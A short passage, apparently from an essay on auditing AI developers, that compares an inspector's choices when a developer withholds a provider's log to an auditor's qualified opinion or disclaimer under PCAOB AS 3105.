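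If the developer withholds the provider's log, the inspector can't sign the first statement either. When a company restricts an audit or evidence is lacking, PCAOB's *AS 3105* allows a financial auditor to give a qualified opinion or no opinion. An inspector could similarly limit the opinion to the transcripts in the archive and state that the developer refused access to the log. If the regulator is mainly worried about deleted transcripts, giving no opinion would be better, because many readers will notice the word "passed" and miss the qualification.
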